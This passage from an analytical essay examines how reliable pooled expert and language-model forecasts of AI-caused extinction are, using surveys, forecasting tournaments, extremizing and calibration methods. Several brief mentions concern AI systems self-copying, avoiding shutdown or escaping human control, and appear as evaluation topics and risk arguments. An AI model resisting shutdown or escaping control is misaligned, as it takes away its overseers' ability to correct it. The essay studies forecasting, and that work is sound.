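With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,489 respondents to the 2024 survey provide about as much evidence as five independent experts, and a hundred of them would have provided almost as much. A larger survey would still reduce sampling error and give a better picture of what researchers believe, but it would do little to show whether they are right.

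The limit exists because each error has two parts. One part, with variance *r*σ², is common to all the experts, and the other is personal. Averaging cancels the personal parts but leaves the common part unchanged. If a thousand people read the time from the same clock, their average will correct for misreadings but not for a clock that is ten minutes slow. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the common part as a constant error that adding experts doesn't reduce.

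Researchers can't tell from a survey how large the common part of the experts' error is, because an error they all share doesn't change the differences between their answers. For questions with known answers, researchers can estimate *r* by checking whether experts tend to err in the same direction. For a single event that hasn't happened, they have to assume a value for *r*.

The assumption greatly affects the uncertainty. The log-odds curve fitted earlier to the 2024 answers had a median of 10.4% and a standard deviation of 1.64. If the errors were independent, the right figure would probably lie between 9.6% and 11.2% (a 95% range). If *r* is 0.2, the same spread of answers implies a common error with a standard deviation of about 0.82, and the range widens to 2–37%.

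A similar correction makes the voting formula less sensitive to the number of yes votes. It can be roughly approximated by giving the 100 votes the combined weight of 4.8, the effective number of experts when *r* is 0.2. A reader who again starts at 10% then stays close to it, ending at 8.5%, 10% or 12% after 10, 15 or 20 yes votes out of 100, instead of 0.3%, 14% or 90%.

### Where the correlation comes from

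People who answer separately and in private are not necessarily independent in the statistical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence, concepts or methods. AI researchers take similar courses, use the same techniques and see the same results at the same conferences. Much of the case for and against catastrophe also depends on a few arguments, such as arguments about whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves. A flaw in one of these arguments could mislead everyone who relies on it.

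Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, changed Condorcet's model so that all jurors get the same evidence but interpret it independently. Their example is a trial in which the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene. A larger jury is better at finding the best interpretation of the evidence, but it can't discover that the evidence is misleading. As the jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence points to the truth, which can be well below 100%.

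We can make the same change to the voting example. Suppose the published evidence has a 70% chance of looking alarming if a catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if none is. Each researcher says yes with probability 20% if the evidence looks alarming and 10% if it doesn't. When 20 out of 100 say yes, a reader can be nearly sure that the evidence looks alarming. But alarming evidence multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by only 70/30, so a reader who started at a probability of 10% ends at about 20%. If a million researchers voted and 20% said yes, the reader would still end below 21%.

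Earlier surveys can also make experts' answers correlated. The 2023 results appeared early in 2024 and newspapers reported them, so researchers who answered in December 2024 could have seen them. Someone whose own reading suggested 1% might reasonably have moved to 3% after learning that the median was 5%. Treating the new survey as fresh evidence would then count the old answers twice. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that exchange estimates, where information can return to its source as part of someone else's estimate and make the combined result overconfident. Social influence can also bring people's estimates closer together without making them more accurate, according to research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*.

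Some experts have evidence that others lack. The company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues may know of results that outsiders haven't seen, and people in different specialties notice different problems. The correlation is therefore probably well below 1, but the table shows that even a correlation of 0.05 would make the 1,489 respondents equivalent to about twenty independent ones.

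### The answers of 241 language models

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are an extreme case of opinions with a common source. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk questioned 241 models from 33 developers, and their answers to the general wording clustered around 10%. If the answers were independent, the margin of sampling error for their mean would be only 0.6 percentage points, and their agreement would seem to confirm the researchers' figure.

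Kauk warns that the models' answers "are not independent judgments". They probably reflect the training data, including published polls of experts, and developers' choices in shaping the models' behavior. The models mentioned surveys, polls, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Newer models also agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points compared with 5.5, which Kauk suggests could come from sharing more training data.

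The models can't all have copied the 2024 survey's median of 10%, because about half of them came out before March 5, 2026, and AI Impacts didn't publish that survey until September. But the 10% could have come from earlier sources, including the 2022 and 2023 medians for the loss-of-control wording. That wording matches most of the models' answers, 88% of which gave loss of control as the most likely cause.

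Simple copying doesn't fully explain the models' estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk thinks better models may be drawing on some knowledge of their own abilities, but says the data don't show this. Better models could also have absorbed more of what worried people have written.

Researchers can measure how much language models' errors overlap when the right answers are known. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) reports a test by Kohli in which nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.44, and at that level even 241 models would provide little more information than two independent votes. Judging sentences is very different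 from forecasting extinction, so the result only gives an idea of how large the overlap can be.

### When to push a pooled forecast away from 50%

Forecasters sometimes find that an average is too cautious and move it closer to 0% or 100%. They call this extremizing. The usual method multiplies the log-odds by a factor greater than one. For a pooled probability *p* and a factor *d*, the new probability is

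p^d/(p^d + (1 − p)^d).

A factor of two, for example, changes 70% to 84% and 10% to 1.2%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving a combined forecast further from 50% can improve it. First, random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean toward 50%, because someone who should say 99% can be too high by at most one percentage point but too low by many. These errors don't affect the median in the same way. Second, forecasters know they lack some of the evidence, so they stay closer to 50%. If different people lack different pieces, the group as a whole knows more than any one of them and should be more confident.

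Suppose three experts start at a probability of 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5. Each then estimates 60%, so their average is also 60%. But someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, to about 3.4 to 1, and estimate 77%.

Baron and colleagues tested the method on a forecasting project that recruited more than 2,000 people to predict international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They chose the factors that would have made the pooled forecasts most accurate.

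| Forecasters | Best factor for the mean | Best factor for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves more expert | 2.43 | 1.78 |
| Rated themselves less expert | 3.08 | 2.34 |

The smaller factors for self-rated experts fit the explanation, since people who think they have most of the evidence have less reason to moderate their forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a related method that extremizes the average log-odds, and tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts.

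Applying the experts' factors to the 2024 survey would change the median from 10% to 2.0% and the mean from 18.2% to 2.5%. This would be justified only if the researchers had about as much separate evidence as the forecasters did. If the three experts who said 60% had all seen the same piece of evidence, the right pooled answer would be 60%, without correction. Baron and colleagues likewise say that no correction is needed when forecasters know that they have all the available information. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

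Random error could still justify correcting the mean when everyone has the same evidence. For the 2024 answers, multiplying the log odds of the 18.2% mean by about 1.5 gives roughly the median of 10%, so a reader who thinks the high answers are mostly noise can use the median instead. There is no reason to make this correction if the high answers reflect serious disagreement.

Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction, because it pushes the average further from 50%, while separate evidence should push it further from where the researchers started. The model in Baron and colleagues' paper assumes that people with little information stay near 50%, but a researcher who knows nothing about AI risk might start at 1%, because human extinction would be so unusual. Suppose two researchers start at 1%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Each piece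 of evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so together they raise the probability from 1% to 55%. Extremizing the average of the two estimates with a factor of two would instead lower it from 10% to 1.2%.

Choosing the factor is also a problem. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the factor is another number that whoever pools the forecasts has to choose. They can use past results to choose it for elections and other frequent events, but not for an AI catastrophe.

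### Why two groups stayed apart after sharing their evidence

If experts disagree because they have seen different evidence, their views should move closer together when they share it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of this that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks the participants read background material, discussed it online and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

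Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Their question was narrower than the AI Impacts question because a collapse counted only if the population or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
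| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The discussion explains little of even the fall from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

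Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, which the institute considered moderate evidence that the participants had tried hard enough and understood each other. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best test questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

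The groups disagreed more about the long run and about how to reason. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. When the forecast covered the next thousand years and included other severe harms as well as extinction, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned. The groups therefore differed greatly over the timing and form of the harm.

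The gap therefore doesn't come mainly from separate facts that the two groups could combine. Each group looks more like one way of thinking held by eleven people than like eleven independent opinions, so an average of the forecasts depends largely on whom the organizers recruit. If every skeptic said 0.12% and every concerned participant said 20%, equal numbers would give a mean of about 10%, while nine skeptics for each concerned participant would give 2.1%. Recruiting more people from either group would change the average without adding much evidence.

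The study's 22 participants are too few to show how common either way of thinking is among AI researchers. The concerned participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and from the effective altruism community, so they may have had more in common than a random sample of concerned researchers would.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks people would mostly take such a change to mean that their peers had learned something important, which is a sensible reason to follow them. But if researchers follow their peers in this way, one discovery could raise thousands of answers in a later survey, and the size of the rise would be a poor measure of how strong the new evidence was.

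## Testing the experts' probabilities against events

Shared errors would matter less if they were small. Comparing the experts' probabilities with events would show how large their errors are, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and a few years without one are very weak evidence. The available tests therefore use other forecasts, and these tests are useful only if skill at those forecasts carries over to forecasting extinction.

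### What a quiet year proves

Calibration is easiest to check when there are many similar events. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 10% chance on a hundred different days can count afterward on how many of them it rained, but with extinction there is only one event to count.

Suppose one person gave a catastrophe in 2025 a 1% chance and another gave it 10%. The year passed without one, which the first person had considered 99% likely and the second 90% likely. That outcome favors the first person by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now give the first a 52% chance of being the better forecaster. If both repeated their forecasts every year, it would take about 24 years without a catastrophe for the factor to reach ten.

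The survey forecasts take much longer to test. If one person gave catastrophe a 10% chance over the next 100 years and another gave it 1%, it would take the full century without a catastrophe to favor the 1% forecast by the same factor of 1.1.

Bolder forecasts with closer deadlines are easier to test. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If that condition held and humanity survived the three years, the outcome would favor a 1% forecast over his by a factor of 3.3. If governments regulated AI in that time, the condition would fail and nobody could score his forecast. In the interview that the paper cites, Geoffrey Irving gave no deadline for his estimate of about one in two, so no number of years without a catastrophe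 can refute it.

A catastrophe would favor a 10% forecast over a 1% forecast by a factor of ten, but if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to record it. The direct evidence people can collect about extinction forecasts will therefore always favor the lower ones, and only slightly.

### Milestones in mathematics

The AI Impacts surveys also ask when AI will be able to do particular tasks. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to.

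The respondents expected AI to take a long time to master advanced mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, their combined forecast reached 50% after 22 years (2045) for proving theorems that top journals would publish, and after 27 years (2050) for solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A month earlier, the company had claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium Prize problem, using the same model. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors, and journal referees have not had time to judge any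 of them. If even a few are good enough for a top journal, the first milestone arrived about 19 years before its 50% date.

Half of all events should happen before their 50% date, so an early arrival doesn't by itself show that the forecast was bad. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% date 22 years away would imply a 9% chance of arrival within the first three years, and one 27 years away would imply a 7% chance. Events should therefore sometimes arrive two decades before dates like these, but not often. The two milestones also depend on much the same ability, so two early arrivals are only slightly stronger evidence against the forecasts than one.

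If OpenAI's theorems hold up, the respondents also got the order of events wrong, because AI produced publishable theorems before it wrote a bestselling novel. Grace and colleagues note that the respondents had expected the novel to come 20 years before the theorems.

Scoring such forecasts now gives a biased result. Most of the predicted dates lie after 2026, so the only milestones anyone can score are those that AI reached early. If researchers expected AI to master a task in 2028 and it does so in 2040, they will have overestimated progress, but that error can't be counted yet. A fair test needs questions with fixed dates that have passed, whatever the outcome.

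### Changes between surveys

Following forecasts over time is another way to look for errors. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because someone who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, and Portfolio gives 2042 for 2024. Three shifts in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, and the first was only one year, but the later two are large for surveys taken so close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, describes the same shift toward earlier dates in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. Forecasters of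 several kinds seem to have expected slower progress than occurred.

Grace and colleagues found that respondents to the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 shorter-term tasks in the 2016 survey and earlier dates for the other three. This might mean that researchers were too optimistic in 2016.

The survey method is another possible explanation. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on the list, even those that AI could arguably do already. Nearly a year after the launch of ChatGPT, the 2023 respondents still had to say when AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay. To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's forecast. Each curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the combined date always lies in the future. If people answer "in about five years" in every survey, the date moves later each time, even if AI mastered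 the task in between.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best test so far comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

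Grace and colleagues list the participants' median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The intervals show how far each median could be off because the groups were small.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

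The AI experts' odds were about eight times the superforecasters'. Evidence that one group forecasts better would be a reason to prefer its number, and the organizers included short-term questions partly to get such evidence.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the largest surprises about AI came from four tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

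| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities each group gave them would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved, and a person who was wrong about that would be wrong about all of them. If the four results count as only one piece of evidence, the ratio is about 3 to 1. Even that is much stronger evidence than a year without a catastrophe provides.

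Experts were more accurate on these questions, but over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected clean energy to advance faster than it did. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the same people can be too cautious about one technology and too optimistic about another, and it would be rash to correct all their forecasts in one direction.

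Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is good evidence for pooling forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

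### Did the accurate forecasters worry more?

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

The superforecasters were no better than the AI experts at forecasting here, which rules out a popular reason for dismissing the experts' 3%. Another popular argument dismisses the superforecasters' 0.38% because they misjudged AI benchmarks, but that argument needs evidence that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction.

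But the test could have missed a modest connection between forecasting skill and risk estimates. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, because luck also affects the score. If a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, and chance alone can produce correlations of that size among 169 people. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they show little about whether people who forecast AI well expect more danger.

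The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.99/0.91). Forecasts of improbable progress, like forecasts of extinction, are hard to discredit by waiting, but if the progress happens, someone will be able to record it.

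### The expert panel's first results

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is too new to have a long record, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one outcome already clear enough to score. The panel forecast the best accuracy any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, so the final figure for 2026 must be at least 33%.

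The experts therefore expected AI to take about four years longer to reach a score that it has already reached. This is a single question, and it can be scored early only because AI beat the forecast. But the result is consistent with the four surprises in the tournament, which makes it harder to attribute those to bad luck.

In the survey that closed on June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models. A slightly different question would have resolved as a yes within days, so whether a forecast looks too low can depend on a few words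 in the question.

Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. The panel's question about whether AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage may help, since it could resolve within a few years. It would test whether experts can forecast AI accidents, which is more relevant to AI catastrophe than a programming test but still far from testing whether they can forecast extinction.

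### If progress is faster than expected, is the risk higher?

Experts have underestimated AI progress, and they may have underestimated the danger too. There are three good arguments for this. First, many panelists wrote that faster progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt, and their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. Second, if most of the danger comes with very capable machines, then the sooner those machines arrive, the more of the danger falls before any fixed date, such as 2100. Third, in the tournament, the experts forecast the AI questions more accurately than the superforecasters did and also gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction.

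The third argument is weak because it compares only two groups, which differ in many other ways. Individual participants showed no such pattern.

Beliefs about how fast AI will advance also explain less of the disagreement over risk than one might expect. In the institute's later project with skeptical and concerned forecasters, both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, but their probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. A forecaster who correctly predicts when powerful AI arrives could still be wrong about whether people can control it.

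The AI Impacts surveys don't show researchers' timelines and their estimates of the danger moving together. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome from it fell from 14% to 9%. Between 2023 and 2024, the date moved another five years closer, but the mean for the more generally worded question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If researchers thought that faster progress greatly increased the danger, the change in 2023 should have raised their estimates, unless other news reassured them at the same time.

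Fast progress could even lower the chance of the worst outcomes if it causes smaller accidents while people can still respond. Some panelists expected these warnings to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of the population.

On balance, the errors about progress justify a moderate increase in forecasts with a deadline. With a 25% chance of rapid progress, the panel's medians gave a total risk of 4% by 2100. If recent events led a reader to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the total would rise to 6%. A forecast without a deadline should change less, because it includes the risk from HLMI whether HLMI arrives in 2035 or 2045.

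### Two dates for nearly the same event

Forecasts can also be tested without waiting for any event, because if they contradict one another, at least some must be wrong. The clearest contradiction in the AI Impacts surveys is about when machines will be able to replace human labor. Some questions are about HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and others are about full automation of labor, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

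Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, and full automation should not come later than HLMI. But respondents in every survey expected full automation decades after HLMI. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
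| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If both questions describe the same event, at least one of the two 2024 dates must be off by 28 years or more.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Fear of a disruption could explain some of the delay in the dates for full automation, but hardly half a century of it. Also, before the question about full automation, respondents dated the automation of four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well choose a later date than someone who thinks about "every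 task" in general.

The 2023 survey also estimated timelines by a third method, asking researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. At that pace, the median time remaining was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This is fairly close to the HLMI estimate, but the method assumes a constant pace and treats each area separately.

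A probability of catastrophe calculated from timing forecasts depends on which survey questions are used. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048. The HLMI question alone gave 50% by 2047. With a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome once such machines exist, the combined forecast gives a 1.8% chance of catastrophe (0.20 × 9%), compared with 4.5% in the earlier calculation.

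The extinction questions have a similar problem. Answers were higher for extinction from loss of control of AI than for extinction from AI in general, even though the general question includes loss of control. The answer format also changes the results. These inconsistencies are evidence that many respondents have no settled probability in mind and make one up when asked. An average of made-up numbers can still contain information, but readers should not expect it to be precise.

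### How experts do in other fields

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and one of the tournament's organizers, ran the best-known study of expert forecasting. Over about two decades he collected tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics from 284 specialists, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the specialists were only slightly better than chance, and they did not beat simple rules, such as extending the current trend, in any area. They did no better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. Specialists who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Accuracy fell toward chance for events about five years away.

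Tetlock's experts were also too sure of themselves. Events they had called impossible happened roughly 15% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to extinction, because Tetlock asked about ordinary outcomes, such as whether a country's economy would grow faster or slower, and one of a few listed outcomes had to occur. But it does show that a very low probability may reflect an expert's confidence more than their knowledge, whether the expert is skeptical or worried.

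Tetlock's later, more encouraging research found that some people forecast consistently well, and that training and teamwork improve their results. But their record comes from questions that resolved within months or a year or two. The tournament was meant to test whether this skill extends to long-term risk, and its results so far show no sign that it does.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a new generation of forecasting tournaments that would hold forecasters strictly accountable for short-term accuracy while they work on questions relevant to extinction.

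### Cooke's method

If some experts forecast better than others, a reader would want to give their forecasts more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Engineers and scientists use it to assess risks on which data are scarce, such as accidents at nuclear plants. The method has six steps.

1. The analyst chooses test questions from the experts' field, often about ten or more. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.
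2. For each quantity, the experts give a low value, a middle value and a high value. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. They answer the questions of real interest in the same way.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each of the four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
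4. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck.
5. An information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be calibrated by giving very wide ones.
6. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, drops experts whose calibration is below a cutoff, and averages the remaining experts' answers to the real questions with these weights.

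With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's four ranges should contain about one, nine, nine and one of the true answers. Suppose one expert's counts are two, eight, nine and one, and another's are five, five, six and four. The first expert's calibration score is 0.83. The second's is 0.0009, because nine of the 20 answers fell in the lowest and highest ranges, where only about two should have. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about 900 times the weight of the second.

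Testing experts' probabilities against events depends on test questions that call for the same skill as predicting a catastrophe. An engineer who can estimate how often valves fail deserves some trust about a new valve. For an AI catastrophe, the available questions concern benchmark scores, computing costs, company revenues or small accidents. An expert could answer all of these well and still have no idea whether a machine much smarter than people would stay under control. Questions closer to the subject, such as how often AI systems resist being switched off in experiments, have answers that many experts already know or that depend heavily on the details of the experiment.

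The choice of test questions could also determine the combined probability. The tournament's medians were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate on all 38 questions, so they would get similar weights, and the average would be 1.7%. If only the four AI questions counted, the 65 to 1 weighting calculated earlier would favor the AI experts and give almost 3%. Cooke's method is more complex than this weighting but would require the same choice, and no resolved question shows which set of tests is right.

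The AI Impacts survey could use the method after the fact only if the organizers scored each respondent's milestone forecasts as they resolve. But each respondent gave dates for only four of the 39 tasks, which is too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

### Correcting the odds

A reader who can't measure the experts' errors can still ask how much a given error would matter. The natural way to do this is to multiply the odds by a factor *k*, which turns a probability *p* into

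k × p/(1 − p + k × p).

A stated probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1:9. If the true odds are three times lower, they are 1:27, or a probability of 3.6%. If they are three times higher, they are 3:9, or 25%. Both differ from the stated odds by 1.1 on the log-odds scale.

No evidence supports a factor of three in particular. The tournament suggests that it may be too small. Two groups with equally good records gave odds of extinction that differed by a factor of eight, so at least one group's odds must be off by a factor of at least 2.8, the square root of eight. The table shows both factors for the 2023 and 2024 medians and the 2024 mean.

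| Stated probability | Wrong by up to a factor of three | Wrong by up to a factor of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7–14% | 0.7–30% |
| 10% | 3.6–25% | 1.4–47% |
| 18.2% | 6.9–40% | 2.7–64% |

The best single estimate within these ranges may differ from the stated one. If a reader thinks that 3.6% and 25% are equally likely to be right, their own probability should be the average, 14%. This is above the stated 10% because tripling small odds raises the probability more than dividing them by three lowers it. If the reader instead thinks the experts are four times as likely to be too worried as not worried enough, their probability should be 0.8 × 3.6% + 0.2 × 25%, or 7.9%.

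The direction of the error therefore matters as much as its size, and the evidence on direction is mixed. Experts underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise their probabilities of a catastrophe by a given date somewhat. But question wording may have inflated their answers, and superforecasters with an equally good record gave far lower ones. A reader who replaced the mean with the median because the high answers looked like noise has already made part of the downward correction, and applying the full correction afterward would count that part twice.

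## Deciding what the resulting figure can be used for

If the experts' odds could be wrong by a factor of eight in either direction, the 2024 median of 10% could mean anything from 1.4% to 47%. Whether such a wide range is useful depends on its purpose. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that people also make forecasts for small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. None of these purposes requires an accurate forecast, but a government that restricts AI because of a forecast needs some reason to trust it.

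### The case against using any number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

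A tested model can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government decisions.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which a skeptic might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record of predicting elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecast that aliens will land. They add that ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate rare risks. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, with a score based on the logarithm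 of the probability given to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

This overstates the difficulty, because the two forecasters are scored on different events, only one in a hundred of which has a true probability below 1%. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 events would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event also had a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. But nobody has 300 resolved forecasts about unprecedented AI disasters, so the practical conclusion still holds.

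Without a shared basis, estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor think, partly on political grounds, that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply pool researchers' answers, which would include the 18.2% and the 51%. They hold that a democratic government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it forbids companies to release AI models openly, for instance, it should give them a better reason than somebody's guess. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to using such forecasts in research or private decisions.

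### Whether a decision can do without a probability

The usual reply is that a decision can depend on a probability even when no one states it. A government that rejects a safety measure as too expensive for such an unlikely danger has judged the probability to be below some level. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgment when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable.

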